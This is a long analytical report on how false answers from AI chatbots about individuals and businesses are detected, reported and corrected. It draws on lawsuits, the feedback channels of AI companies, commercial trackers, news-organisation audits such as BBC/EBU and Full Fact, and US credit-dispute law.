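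Google objected that a letter to its legal department doesn't show what its engineers knew, and that Starbuck hadn't explained how Google could have fixed the problem. Adams found no binding rule that required Starbuck to contact the right engineers or propose a repair. But if the case reaches trial, a letter that quotes each false answer and asks Google to pass it to the responsible team will be far more useful than a general complaint.

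Starbuck's other evidence of malice is also AI output, which allegedly described a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Adams called the theory "sensational" but allowed it for the same reason as the user count. If a leading question can get the model to confirm claims about Starbuck's supposed victims, another could as easily get it to confirm claims about hidden motives.

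### Who gets heard

Starbuck sued Meta before he sued Google. According to *Starbuck v. Meta* (2025), Meta's AI had told users that he had taken part in the Capitol riot and been arrested and charged. Meta settled in August 2025, about four months after he sued. It also hired him to advise on "ideological and political bias" in its AI, according to techyes.pages.dev, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

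The settlement gave Starbuck access that very few people have, but it probably did little for others with a similar problem. His role concerned political bias, which is not the problem when a chatbot accuses an unknown Norwegian of murder. Starbuck also has strong political views, so he has more reason to look for errors that hurt conservatives than for errors that favour them.

The settlement also did not apply to other companies. In the month that Meta settled, Google's AI allegedly repeated the false riot claim four times. News reports about the Meta case may have made the problem worse by putting Starbuck's name next to the riot on more web pages, though nothing in the Delaware opinion shows this.

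Starbuck's fame got him a reply from a Google employee within a day, while Holmen received a form letter. But Starbuck says the contact didn't stop the false answers and that he made progress only when he went to court. An ordinary American would have one legal advantage over him, because a private person usually has to prove only negligence. That doesn't help somebody who can't afford a lawyer or never learns that anyone read the answer. Holmen's nearest equivalent to Starbuck's legal team was the non-profit noyb, which could act for him because the GDPR lets such groups represent people who complain.

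### Monitoring on behalf of individuals

Reputation firms offer to do this checking for a fee, and some, like Reputation Resolutions, also offer to fix the sources behind a false answer. That could help a man whom a chatbot has confused with a namesake, because he can publish a profile showing that they are different people. Fixing sources wouldn't have helped Bernklau much, since his court reports were accurate, and in Holmen's case there seems to have been no source to fix.

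Holmen could have published more about himself to give ChatGPT accurate information to find. A company does this willingly because it wants attention. A private person would have to give up some privacy to protect his reputation, by putting his family's details online in response to a chatbot's false claim about a crime involving them.

Holmen could also have paid for a tracker. If the murder story appeared in 1 percent of answers, he would have needed 299 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. At one run a day on a $29 monthly plan, that would take about ten months and cost $290 for a single chatbot. Few people would pay this to look for an accusation they have no reason to expect. If 100 people a year asked ChatGPT about Holmen, at that rate one of them on average would read that he had killed his sons. That person could be an employer or the parent of one of his sons' friends.

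Checking many people at once would be cheaper. A regulator or non-profit could ask a chatbot about 10,000 ordinary people, once each, and pick out every answer that accuses someone of a serious crime without citing a source. Wen and colleagues estimate that the queries would cost a few hundred dollars at most. The inspector would need reference answers only from the few people the chatbot had accused. It would also need a lawful way to use people's names, and it would miss most of the individuals at risk. But if 1 percent of answers contained an invented crime, it would find about 100, enough to show that Holmen's case wasn't isolated.

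## What reaches the AI companies and what they do with it

Suppose Marlpit, the made-up bicycle firm, discovers that ChatGPT gives its battery guarantee as one year instead of two. Marlpit can rate the answer, fill in a form, or supply the right figure through a business profile. Each route gives OpenAI different information, and OpenAI doesn't promise that any of them will change the answer.

### Ratings, report forms and privacy requests

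The quickest option is the thumbs-down button under the answer. OpenAI tells users who want to report a conversation to press it, select "Safety or Legal concern" and follow the prompts. That route is for content that may break OpenAI's terms of use or the law, and an answer that understates a guarantee by a year may do neither. Marlpit would have to report an ordinary mistake as a safety or legal concern, or give the answer a thumbs-down and hope somebody looks at it.

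OpenAI also has a web form. According to *Report Content*, the company asks for links to the content and, if the reporter thinks it is illegal, a detailed explanation and the specific law. The reporter should get a message confirming receipt. If OpenAI acts because of a policy violation, it notifies the owner of the content, but it doesn't promise to tell the reporter. Notifying the owner makes less sense for an answer that ChatGPT wrote than for a forum post, which somebody owns.

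OpenAI says that its Model Quality team may review reported websites and apply filters so that ChatGPT stops relying on unreliable ones. If the one-year guarantee came from a careless dealer's site, Marlpit's report could also improve answers about the other manufacturers whose products the dealer sells. But Marlpit could also report a newspaper that covered its battery recall. OpenAI doesn't mention notifying websites that it filters, so the newspaper might never get a chance to object.

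Individuals can separately ask OpenAI to keep inaccurate information about them out of ChatGPT's answers, even without an account, according to OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*. They have to send proof of identity, links to the chats and precise reasons. Someone who heard about the answer from a neighbour may not have a link. If OpenAI refuses, the person can complain to a data protection regulator. In its privacy policy for countries outside Europe, as copied in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, OpenAI also invites people to ask for corrections.

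OpenAI judges accuracy from the evidence that the person complaining sends and "cannot independently investigate disputed facts". It gives weight to authoritative sources such as court decisions, so an acquittal can help someone disputing a claim that they committed a crime. But Arve Hjalmar Holmen, the Norwegian whom ChatGPT accused of murdering his sons, had no acquittal to send because nobody had ever charged him.

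According to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*, feedback on an answer includes the associated conversation, any files the user uploaded, and personal content Gemini took from connected apps. Trained staff review the feedback, and Google may keep it for up to three years, detached from the user's account. Google doesn't mention replying to users, and detaching the feedback from their accounts would make it hard to reply later. Users can also report an answer for legal reasons through a separate menu. Formal letters don't necessarily work any better. Robby Starbuck, who is suing Google over false answers, says its lawyers received his letters before Google's AI gave those answers.

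| Channel | What the company collects | What the reporter hears back |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT thumbs-down | The answer and the type of problem | No reply mentioned |
| OpenAI report form | Links, an explanation and any law broken | Confirmation of receipt |
| ChatGPT personal data request | Proof of identity, links to chats, reasons and evidence | Possibly further questions; OpenAI may refuse |
| Gemini rating | The conversation, files and any comment | No reply mentioned |

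Neither company says in its instructions that it publishes the reports it receives or the number of answers it changed as a result. OpenAI treats submissions to its form as confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a company fixes most of the errors reported to it or none.

### Business profiles and product feeds

On 10 November 2026, OpenAI opened Business Hub, a channel that suits Marlpit better. A company can use it to claim its profile and keep its information current, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Businesses in ChatGPT*. Schwartz (2026), in *Businesses in ChatGPT Now Live*, explains that a company proves ownership by answering a text or call to its main phone number, or by changing its website's DNS records, the settings that connect a domain name to its services. Retailers can also upload product feeds, which list goods with their prices and availability. The service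 is free for now and open to eligible businesses wherever ChatGPT is available, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Launches Businesses In ChatGPT*.

Marlpit could enter its two-year guarantee in the profile that afternoon, if there is room for it. But OpenAI's *Businesses in ChatGPT* says only that ChatGPT "may use" what a company supplies, so ChatGPT might still find the dealer's page and give the guarantee as one year.

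The ownership check also establishes only that the information came from Marlpit. Marlpit could use it to correct a harmful error, but could also introduce a flattering one by entering five years instead of two. A product feed is safer in this respect because customers will notice if the price in ChatGPT differs from the price at the checkout.

The bigger drawback for oversight is that a company can correct its own details without reporting that ChatGPT got them wrong. OpenAI then receives the correct guarantee terms for one bicycle firm but doesn't learn that ChatGPT is giving the wrong terms for 30 others because of a careless dealer's site.

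### What the official reports count

Business Hub also gives companies some figures on their appearances in ChatGPT. Before it opened, OpenAI shared such figures only with publishers that had licensed their content to it, according to Practical Ecommerce's *Bing's AI Performance Report Gets Better*. Google and Microsoft had already started offering reports to anyone who runs a website.

- OpenAI counts mentions, profile views and clicks, and lists common topics in conversations where ChatGPT cites the company's site.
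- Google counts how often users saw links to a site in its AI features, by page, country, device and date, as Google's *Generative AI performance report (Search)* explains. It launched the report in June 2026, and by August many more sites had it, still without clicks or queries, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report Expands To More* (2026).
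- Microsoft counts how often Copilot, Bing's AI summaries and some partners cite a site. Microsoft's *Introducing AI Performance in Bing Webmaster Tools Public Preview* says it also shows a sample of "grounding queries", the phrases the AI used to find the pages it cited.

The figures from Google, OpenAI and Microsoft aren't comparable. Forrester (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, And Microsoft Now Report AI Visibility*, warns that they will never match because each company counts something different. In ChatGPT's Business Hub, a brand name alone doesn't count as a "mention", according to Semrush's *ChatGPT Business Hub now shows mentions and clicks*.

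None of these measures covers the content of the answers. Marlpit's count of mentions would go up by one whether ChatGPT gave the guarantee as one year, two or five. Clicks won't reveal the error either, because few users check the source. *ChatGPT builds mention and click charts for verified businesses* (Rijo, 2026) cites a confidential OpenAI report in which one publisher's top page appeared in 185,000 conversations in a month and received 3,800 clicks, or about 2 percent.

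The reports could still improve outside audits. Microsoft's grounding queries partly substitute for the real prompts that trackers can't see, although the AI, not the user, writes them. If "Marlpit battery guarantee" appeared often among them, Marlpit would know to test that question first. OpenAI's topics might help in the same way, but a small shop may not see any. Kanchwala notes that the hub shows insights only when there is enough activity to protect users' privacy.

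### Conductor's app inside ChatGPT

A tracking company with hundreds of clients could tell an AI company far more than Marlpit can. Conductor, a New York company whose customers include Mastercard, SAP and FedEx, already has a commercial link with OpenAI. In December 2025, it launched an official app that brings its tracking data into ChatGPT (Conductor, 2025).

The data goes from AI systems to Conductor and back to an AI system. Conductor puts questions to several AI engines and stores the answers. When a customer later asks ChatGPT how their brand is doing, ChatGPT requests the figures from Conductor's server and writes them up. It does this through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting AI systems to outside data.

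So findings about ChatGPT pass through OpenAI's systems as part of one customer's conversation, but people at OpenAI may not read them or treat them as reports of errors. Conductor also says that under its agreement with OpenAI, "excluded metadata" from the app isn't used to train OpenAI's models. Conductor doesn't explain the term on the product page, but it offers the clause as reassurance that customers' data will stay private. The clause wouldn't stop Conductor from sending OpenAI a separate list of errors, but Conductor doesn't mention such a list in its description of the app.

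The list might be short anyway. OpenAI describes the app as a way to review visibility, sentiment, mentions, citations and competitive share. Conductor's suggested questions cover the same topics, including whether AI systems represent a brand "positively, negatively, or neutrally", but not accuracy. Conductor says that OpenAI has verified the app, but by its own account the vetting covered security and technical quality, so it isn't evidence that the app's audits are good.

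No public evidence shows that Conductor passes error findings to OpenAI. It is unclear whether any of the other 200 or so products do so, or whether Google, Anthropic, Microsoft or Perplexity receives such findings from anyone. The available evidence suggests that two other firms do not pass them on. Waikay marks a false claim as a reminder to the client, and Seer Interactive's advice on fixing errors does not involve the AI companies. Private arrangements could exist without being publicly known.

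Conductor also depends on the AI companies for access. It says it collects answers through their official APIs "whenever possible". The alternative is scraping, or using software to copy answers from the app or website. Conductor's *AI Search Performance* says that scraping often violates a website's terms of service. Conductor has an interest in saying so, because it competes with trackers that scrape. But the warning has some basis, since OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use forbade users to extract its output automatically.

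These terms make a good audit harder, because a tracker that follows them may be testing a slightly better product than the public gets. Conductor also lists good standing with AI companies as an advantage of using APIs. A tracker that could lose its access has a reason not to embarrass the company that grants it. AI companies could solve both problems by allowing auditors to run a limited number of automated tests on the consumer app.

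### Pages, searches, names and models

Suppose a report does reach somebody who wants to act on it. The right remedy depends on where the error came from.

If the error came from a web page, the owner of the page can correct it. Marlpit could ask the dealer to do so, then wait for the answer engines to read the page again. Microsoft recommends IndexNow, a service that notifies participating search engines when a page changes, and Bing Places, where local businesses can update their address, opening hours and contact details. A company also has to let the engines read its site. OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers* tells site owners not to block OpenAI's search crawler if they want their content in ChatGPT's summaries. Correcting a page takes little work and helps with every engine that reads it, but it can't fix an error that has no source.

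An AI company can also change retrieval, so that its engine stops using the bad page or prefers a better one. OpenAI's filters on unreliable websites do this, and so would a rule that ranked a manufacturer's own warranty terms above a dealer's summary. Such a change affects many answers at once, which is useful but also dangerous if a filter blocks an honest site. Website owners have much less control. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* says the company has begun testing a setting that keeps a site out of its AI answers. Using it would be a poor choice for Marlpit, because Google could then describe Marlpit only from other people's pages or from training.

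Filtering the answer works even when the claim has no source. An AI company can block a claim, such as any statement that links Marlpit to bankruptcy, or it can block the name entirely. Blocking a name is quick and covers every way of phrasing the question. OpenAI seems to have blocked several people's names, which users discovered by accident.

In late 2024, people noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message when it tried to write the name David Mayer. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and unblocked it. But users found other names with the same effect. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue in 2023 because ChatGPT falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery that he had helped to expose. Another was Jonathan Turley, an American law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of sexual harassment. OpenAI had probably blocked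 their names in response to these complaints.

The blocks stopped the false accusations, but they also prevented ChatGPT from telling anyone that Hood was a whistleblower or discussing Turley's legal work. They affected other people with the same names too. A teacher with a pupil called Brian Hood, for example, couldn't have got ChatGPT to sort the class list. Strangers could also interfere by putting a blocked name in a document, which could cut off ChatGPT's summary of it.

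For a business, having its name blocked would be worse than most errors. If OpenAI blocked "Marlpit", nobody would read about a one-year guarantee, but ChatGPT would never recommend Marlpit bicycles either. If it blocked "Summit Roofing" because one firm of that name had complained, ChatGPT would also stop answering questions about the other firm.

Retraining can change what the model produces without searching, but it is the slowest and most expensive remedy, and a developer is unlikely to retrain a large model to correct one guarantee. The developer could add corrections to the next round of training, but the model might still get the guarantee wrong, or make a new mistake about something it used to get right. Google says it uses feedback to develop its machine-learning technologies, so a report about a Gemini answer may influence a later model, but Google doesn't say that the later model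 will get the reported fact right.

To fix the dealer's mistake, Marlpit should start by getting the page corrected. If ChatGPT still gives one year when it answers without searching, only OpenAI can fix that, and filtering that particular claim would do less damage than blocking the name.

### Would shared findings help?

The best argument for sharing is that a tracker can see patterns that no single client can. Suppose a tracker has 300 clients, and AI answers list a closed office as open for 40 of them. If 30 of those answers cite the same out-of-date directory, the tracker has found a cause. If it tells OpenAI, the company could refresh or filter that directory and correct its answers about thousands of firms that have never paid for an audit. If each of the 40 clients only updates its own profile, the errors about other firms remain.

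Trackers can also detect changes that the AI companies describe only vaguely. In August 2026, the programmer Simon Willison pointed to a tracker's published figures on ChatGPT's background searches. The share of these searches limited to a particular website had been under 1 percent for weeks, then jumped to 16 or 17 percent on 8 August. Two days earlier, OpenAI had announced an update to make ChatGPT "more reliable with facts" for paying users, but had not mentioned this change in how it searched. The figures cover only the prompts that the tracker monitors, but they show that trackers hold evidence of some value to the public.

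An AI company might misuse shared findings, however, by fixing only its answers to the audited prompts. Suppose 5 percent of answers about businesses are wrong, and a tracker's prompts cover a hundredth of the questions people ask. If OpenAI fixed every error the tracker found, the tracker's measured error rate would fall to zero, but the rate across all questions would fall only from 5 to 4.95 percent. It is unknown whether any AI company has done this. It could happen without any intent to cheat, because an engineer given a list of failures would naturally start by fixing those.

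A tracker can test whether OpenAI fixes only the errors it is shown by holding some prompts back. Say the tracker has 2,000 prompts and splits them at random into two halves, each with about 50 wrong answers. It reports the errors in one half to OpenAI and keeps the other half secret. If the secret half still has about 50 errors a month later, OpenAI has probably fixed only what it was shown. A drop to 25 is unlikely to be chance, though OpenAI may have released a better model in the meantime. The tracker has to split the prompts before it looks at the answers, because answers to prompts chosen for their errors will tend to improve on their own.

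A tracker can't easily keep prompts secret from the company that answers them. Conductor queries OpenAI through an official API, so OpenAI could in principle see every prompt in both halves and know who sent it. The tracker would need to send the secret prompts from accounts that OpenAI can't link to it, or write new ones each time.

Shared findings would also be slanted toward the clients' interests. In *Best Way to Provide Feedback for Inaccurate Business Recommendations by Chat GPT?*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, the owner of a London massage business complained that ChatGPT kept recommending a competitor. The owner's evidence was an analysis, made with ChatGPT, that rated the business above the competitor on every criterion. The dispute is over which business gives better massages, so OpenAI has no factual error to correct.

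An AI company could guard against this by accepting only factual claims that come with evidence a stranger can check. That would exclude the massage business, but not a client that reports only the errors that hurt it. So the tracker should send every error it finds in an agreed set of prompts, including those that flatter the client. If Marlpit's tracker reported 40 errors and all of them made Marlpit look bad, OpenAI would have good reason to ask whether it had left out flattering ones. Most clients would probably object to this rule, and a tracker that adopted it alone would lose clients to its competitors.

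The commercial objection is therefore the hardest to answer. Trackers sell their findings, and clients pay partly for privacy. A list of what ChatGPT gets wrong about Marlpit would also show a rival where Marlpit is vulnerable. Vendors that charge to fix such errors would lose work if OpenAI corrected them for free. Trackers do release data when it helps them, and Willison notes that publishing aggregate figures is part of their marketing. But OpenAI couldn't use aggregate figures to correct what ChatGPT says about a guarantee, because it would need to know which company offers it.

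A tracker might advertise a direct channel for reporting errors to OpenAI, since clients would pay more for an audit that got errors fixed. That would overcome the commercial objection, but it could put paying clients' corrections ahead of everyone else's. An AI company could avoid this by accepting the same kind of report from anyone for free. There is a precedent, since software companies already accept reports of security flaws from outsiders.

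### What a useful report would contain

The record can be short. To report the wrong guarantee, Marlpit could send what a good legal notice contains, plus details of the system and the number of runs.

| Item | Marlpit's entry |
|---|---|
| Prompt | "How long does Marlpit guarantee its batteries?", asked in a new conversation |
| System | ChatGPT website, model name, free account in Britain, search on, memory off |
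| Date | 3 December 2026, 10.15 a.m. |
| Answer | The full text, with every cited link |
| Evidence | Marlpit's current warranty terms and a dated copy of the page |
| Run count | Wrong in 8 of 20 runs |

People are most likely to leave out the run count. If 40 percent of answers are wrong, a reviewer at OpenAI who asks the question once has a 60 percent chance of getting the right answer, and might close the case. A reviewer who knew that the error appeared in 8 of 20 runs would try again. Marlpit can also use the run count to check the repair. If it repeats the 20 runs a month later and none is wrong, chance is a very unlikely explanation. The true error rate could still be as high as 14 percent, so Marlpit would need more runs to show that the error had nearly gone.

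The details of the system matter because an engineer who tests the API might never see an error that occurs only on the website. The cited links help engineers choose a fix. If all eight wrong answers cite the dealer's page, OpenAI can start there. If none cites a source, the error may well come from training.

A tracker could automatically fill in everything except the evidence. The evidence for a guarantee is one link, but for a claim about staff turnover it would be personnel records that the company may not want to hand over.

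## Joint audits by news organisations and fact-checkers

Commercial trackers seldom have a reason to publish their findings, but in 2025 and 2026 several news organisations tested AI answers together and released the results. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran the biggest of these projects. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (BBC/EBU, 2025) describes how 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries put the same questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. The BBC had already found serious problems in about half the answers it tested on its own, and wanted to know whether the same problems occurred in other countries and languages.

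### One set of questions for everyone

The organisers took 30 questions from their audiences' real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" They didn't choose questions to provoke errors. Real searches are better evidence of what people want to know than a tracker's invented prompts, though people may phrase things differently for a chatbot.

Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, the broadcasters put these questions to the free consumer versions of the four assistants, which gave them 2,709 answers to mark. They could add local questions, but the headline figures exclude those. Then 271 journalists marked the answers against five criteria, without being told which assistant had written them.

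- Accuracy: are the facts right, and do direct quotes match the source?
- Sourcing: do the cited sources support the claims?
- Opinion and fact: can the reader tell which is which?
- Editorialisation: does the answer add a point of view that the broadcaster's report didn't contain?
- Context: does a non-expert get enough information to understand the answer?

For each criterion, the journalist chose between no issues, some issues, significant issues and "don't know". An inaccuracy counted as significant if it could materially mislead the reader. Project teams then checked that the evidence supported each significant issue. BBC/EBU doesn't mention a similar check of the answers that passed, so the process was probably better at removing false alarms than at finding errors the journalists had missed.

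A client of a private audit can report the errors that hurt it and omit the rest, but each broadcaster in this study had to submit its marks for all 30 questions on a fixed list. If Marlpit, the made-up bicycle firm, and its competitors agreed on a similar list and published every answer, the false five-year guarantee would appear in the results even if Marlpit wanted to leave it out.

The journalists also caught errors about people who hadn't asked for a check. ChatGPT told the BBC that Merseyside Police had reopened a murder investigation after a court cleared the convicted man. According to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation had begun while his appeal was still under way. The journalist who assessed the answer called it unfair to the police.

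### What the 45 percent counts

Forty-five percent of the answers had at least one significant issue, and 81 percent had an issue of some kind. The table shows only the significant issues. The shares in the last column come from the study's published counts and leave out misquotation.

n the last column, the shares come from the study's published counts and leave out misquotation.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Facts |
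|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

Gemini did worst overall because of its sourcing, but it made the fewest serious factual errors. In 42 percent of its answers it gave no link to a specific page, and in 54 percent it made claims about its sources that were wrong or impossible to verify, such as "according to CBC News" above a list of links that didn't include CBC. No other assistant did this in more than 4 percent of answers. Gemini also misquoted people more often, and if misquotations are counted as inaccuracies, the inaccuracy rates of all four assistants fall between 18 and 22 percent.

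The wording of the test may have made Gemini look worse than it would to an ordinary user. Every question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own reports where possible, and BBC/EBU suggests that Gemini may have responded by naming the broadcaster without using its reports. Few people type such a request. Many broadcasters also normally block AI systems from reading their sites, but lifted the blocks for the test. Both choices suited a study of how assistants treat public broadcasters' journalism, but they make the 45 percent figure a less reliable estimate of what the public sees. Without Gemini, the figure would be about 34 percent.

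Some broadcasters may also have marked more strictly than others. The German broadcaster DW found significant issues in 53 percent of the answers it collected. Each broadcaster marked only its own set of answers, so differences between broadcasters' results could reflect worse answers or stricter journalists. Having two broadcasters mark some of the same answers would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

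The share of the BBC's answers with a significant issue fell from 51 percent of 362 in its earlier test, in December 2024, to 37 percent of 237 in the joint one. The drop is probably too large to be chance, but the second test may have been easier. The organisers had to coordinate 22 broadcasters, so they settled the questions further in advance and included fewer fast-moving stories, which assistants handle badly. However, the first test used paid versions of three of the assistants, which may have improved its results.

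### Slow marking and interested markers

Journalists said checking a single answer could take several hours. Even at one hour each, 2,709 answers would take one person about a year and a half. The results came out in October 2025, more than four months after the broadcasters collected the answers. By then, OpenAI had replaced the model behind the free version of ChatGPT.

At the time, the EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026 it was still quoting the October figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). No repeat seems to have appeared, so the figures describe assistants more than a year out of date. The marking scheme is less dated, because the BBC and EBU also published a toolkit that anyone can use to classify the errors.

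The broadcasters had an interest in the result too. Someone who gets the news from a chatbot may not visit a news site, and the report mentions that the Financial Times's search traffic has fallen by 25 to 30 percent. One participant, CBC/Radio-Canada, is among the Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI over copyright. The EBU and two publishers' associations have since used the study to promote a campaign, which FIPP's *Join the call for truth in AI with FACTS IN : FACTS OUT* invites others to endorse. Radiodays Europe reports that the campaign asks AI companies for accuracy, and for permission and payment when they use news. A high error rate helps publishers argue for all three, although an assistant can still misquote an article that its developer has paid to use.

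Hiding the assistants' names and rechecking the significant issues would have limited any bias in the marking. The broadcasters' interests probably affected what the study measured more than how the answers were marked. Sourcing matters a great deal to publishers, and it contributed more to the 45 percent than any other criterion.

Reuters' *AI assistants make widespread errors about the news, new research shows* could quote only earlier, general statements from the companies. Google had said it welcomed feedback on Gemini, and OpenAI and Microsoft had said they were working on the problem of invented answers. Perplexity claimed on its website that one of its "Deep Research" modes was 93.9 percent accurate, but the broadcasters had tested its default search.

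### Full Fact's questions before and after publication

The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact tested whether publishing a correction changes what chatbots say. From February 2026, before publishing each fact-check, its reporters wrote a neutral question about the claim and put it to Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models. They assessed the answers, published the article, and asked the same question again.

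In five months they logged 39 major errors, most of them about pictures and videos. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and a Gemini model all identified a fake photo of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real, and several models gave Belfast as the location of a video of a gas explosion in Russia.

Each of the 39 is a list entry that can cover several models. The 33 entries from before publication describe 60 wrong answers. Grok appears in 23 of the 33, more than twice as many as any other model, and ChatGPT appears in nine. Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so readers can't calculate an error rate from these numbers. Its reporters also chose claims that were fooling people at the time and asked about them before publishing their own correction, which is about the hardest time for a chatbot to answer correctly.

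After publication, every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair photo gave the right answer. Grok also corrected its answer about a faked picture of burning ambulances, and one Gemini model stopped saying that the commentator Katie Hopkins had confronted Muslim MPs in the House of Commons. Both referred to Full Fact's articles, which is better evidence that the articles prompted the corrections than the changed answers alone, because a chatbot's answers can vary when a question is repeated. But two Gemini models still treated an AI-generated image of Earth as a real photo from the Artemis II moon mission. Grok dropped an invented quote from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then wrongly said he wasn't the mayor.

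Unlike a tracker's private report, a published audit can correct some errors by itself, because it adds a reliable page where there was none (a "data void"). This works better for a viral photo than for Marlpit's bicycle guarantee, since few fact-checkers would write an article about Marlpit.

OpenAI and Google both objected that Full Fact had tested their models through APIs, which most people never use. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether using the APIs made the results better or worse. Wang and colleagues found the API slightly more accurate than the app, though on quite different questions. OpenAI's other objection is stronger. Full Fact's prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the pictures or videos themselves, so a model may have had to judge an image it couldn't access. Even then, it should have reported that it couldn't access the image instead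 of calling it real.

Google added that the Gemini models were "out-of-date", and that the Gemini website debunked the same claims when it retested them.

But one of the three, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was from what Full Fact describes as Google's most recent generation, and it appears in seven of the 33 entries. Google ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact-checks were already online, so the retest proves little. X didn't reply about Grok.

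Full Fact is also developing a benchmark for AI answers, the Public Interest AI Trust Benchmark. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first in a planned series of reports on it.

### State propaganda in chatbots and search summaries

NPR, the American public radio network, had taken part in the broadcasters' study. In August 2026 it published *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, a smaller test run with NewsGuard, the company that had reported on chatbots and the Pravda network. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran or their allies, and its fact-checks of them. Together they wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. NewsGuard put the 30 questions to six chatbots by hand, and NPR did the same with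 four search engines.

NPR then checked whether each AI response started by giving the right answer or challenging the false premise, whether it accurately analysed the claim or its source at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. A response that met all three criteria was rated a "debunk", one that met none was a complete failure, and any other was "muddled". For example, NPR didn't count it as a debunk when Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to a French magazine that had never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation.

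The chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. They were also more likely to challenge a false story than an ordinary page of search results was, even though NPR set an easy standard for search engines, passing any results page with at least one relevant link that didn't simply repeat the falsehood.

AI summaries at the top of search results did worse than chatbots and left false stories unchallenged more often than the ordinary links did. Google's summaries still debunked most of the false stories, while Bing's mostly failed to. Bing produced a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its result is based on fewer than 15 answers.

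NPR's findings reached the companies, and some answers changed. Google said it had already updated some of its responses. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions that Bing had failed, Bing stopped showing an AI summary for them. This resembles a narrow repair that improves the results for an audited prompt without improving the system. NPR doesn't report trying the same questions in different words, which would have shown how widely the fix applied.

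Google and DuckDuckGo also complained that the questions were unlike normal searches. They have a point about the leading questions, but the test was about people who have already come across a false story, and some of them will ask leading questions.

### NewsGuard as auditor, supplier and competitor

NewsGuard sells its data to the companies it audits. *Microsoft Copilot Case Study* (2024) says that a partnership with Microsoft lets Copilot use NewsGuard's ratings of news sites and its catalogue of false claims. It is unclear whether that deal still runs, but NewsGuard was still testing Copilot in 2026. NewsGuard's sales page, *Detox Your AI*, offers AI companies the same kinds of data, warnings about new propaganda campaigns, and tests for weaknesses in their models.

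Since June 2026 NewsGuard has also competed with them through NewsGuard AI, a chatbot that answers only from sources NewsGuard considers reliable. It costs $6 a month after a free introductory period, and publishers get half of the revenue, Stelter reported for CNN in *This chatbot wants to solve AI's news problem*. Gordon Crovitz, one of NewsGuard's two chief executives, told him that other chatbots' vulnerability to foreign disinformation was one reason the company "saw an opening in the market".

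NewsGuard benefits when chatbots do badly, because AI companies then have more reason to buy its data and readers have more reason to buy its chatbot. Its marketing uses higher figures than its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), which found in January that 11 chatbots repeated false claims a little over 28 percent of the time. The page for NewsGuard's chatbot gives an average of 35 percent, and the *Detox Your AI* page gives "up to 40+%". These figures may come from different tests, but buyers see the larger ones. Researchers who tested chatbots on the Pravda network's claims also found far fewer false answers than NewsGuard had, though they asked different questions.

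None of this makes NewsGuard's fact-checks wrong. The test with NPR is some evidence that a partner can restrain an auditor with a commercial interest in the results. NewsGuard chose the false stories and supplied the reference answers, but NPR marked the results, published its marking rules and reported in its headline that the chatbots had done "surprisingly well". That finding did not help NewsGuard commercially, since it sells an alternative to the chatbots.

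NewsGuard does its private audits without a news organisation as a partner. An AI company can pay it for a "Misinformation Risk Audit", which tests a model against a sample of false claims. According to NewsGuard, the developer gets a confidential assessment and can then license NewsGuard's data to improve the model. This could fix more errors than a newspaper story would, because the findings go straight to the people who can change the system. But the public doesn't learn what the audit found and can't tell whether the developer acted on it.

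## Credit report disputes and the duty to investigate

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 requires American credit bureaus to investigate disputed entries free of charge, whereas an AI company can decide whether to look into a report of a false answer. The three big bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, keep files on most adults in the United States and sell reports from them to lenders, landlords and employers. Some companies charge to help people dispute entries, much as reputation firms offer to fix AI answers. Credit reporting is therefore the closest long-running example of a system that relies on the people it describes to find errors.

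### From the file to the correction

People can't dispute an entry they have never seen, so the law gives them access to their reports. Mithal, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official, told a Senate subcommittee in 2013 that Americans can get a free report from each national bureau every year. During the pandemic, the bureaus made the reports available weekly, according to the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis. A lender, employer or landlord who turns somebody down because of a report must also tell them, and they can then get a free copy. An applicant whom a landlord rejects because of an AI answer gets no such notice.

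The U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy* sets out what happens next.

1. The person tells the bureau which entry is wrong and can send evidence.
2. Within five business days, the bureau passes the dispute and the relevant evidence to the furnisher, the lender or other company that supplied the entry.
3. The bureau has 30 days to investigate, or up to 45 if the person sends more information in that time. It can stop early if it reasonably considers the dispute frivolous, but it has to give its reasons.
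4. If the entry is inaccurate, incomplete or impossible to verify, the bureau must correct or delete it. It can restore a deleted entry only if the furnisher certifies that the entry is complete and accurate, and it must then tell the person.
5. The bureau sends the person the result and a revised report. If asked, it also notifies people whom the person names and who received the old report in the past six months, or two years if they wanted it for a job.
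6. If the bureau keeps the entry, the person can add a short statement disputing it. Later reports must include the statement or a summary.

A furnisher that discovers its information was wrong also has to send the bureau a correction.

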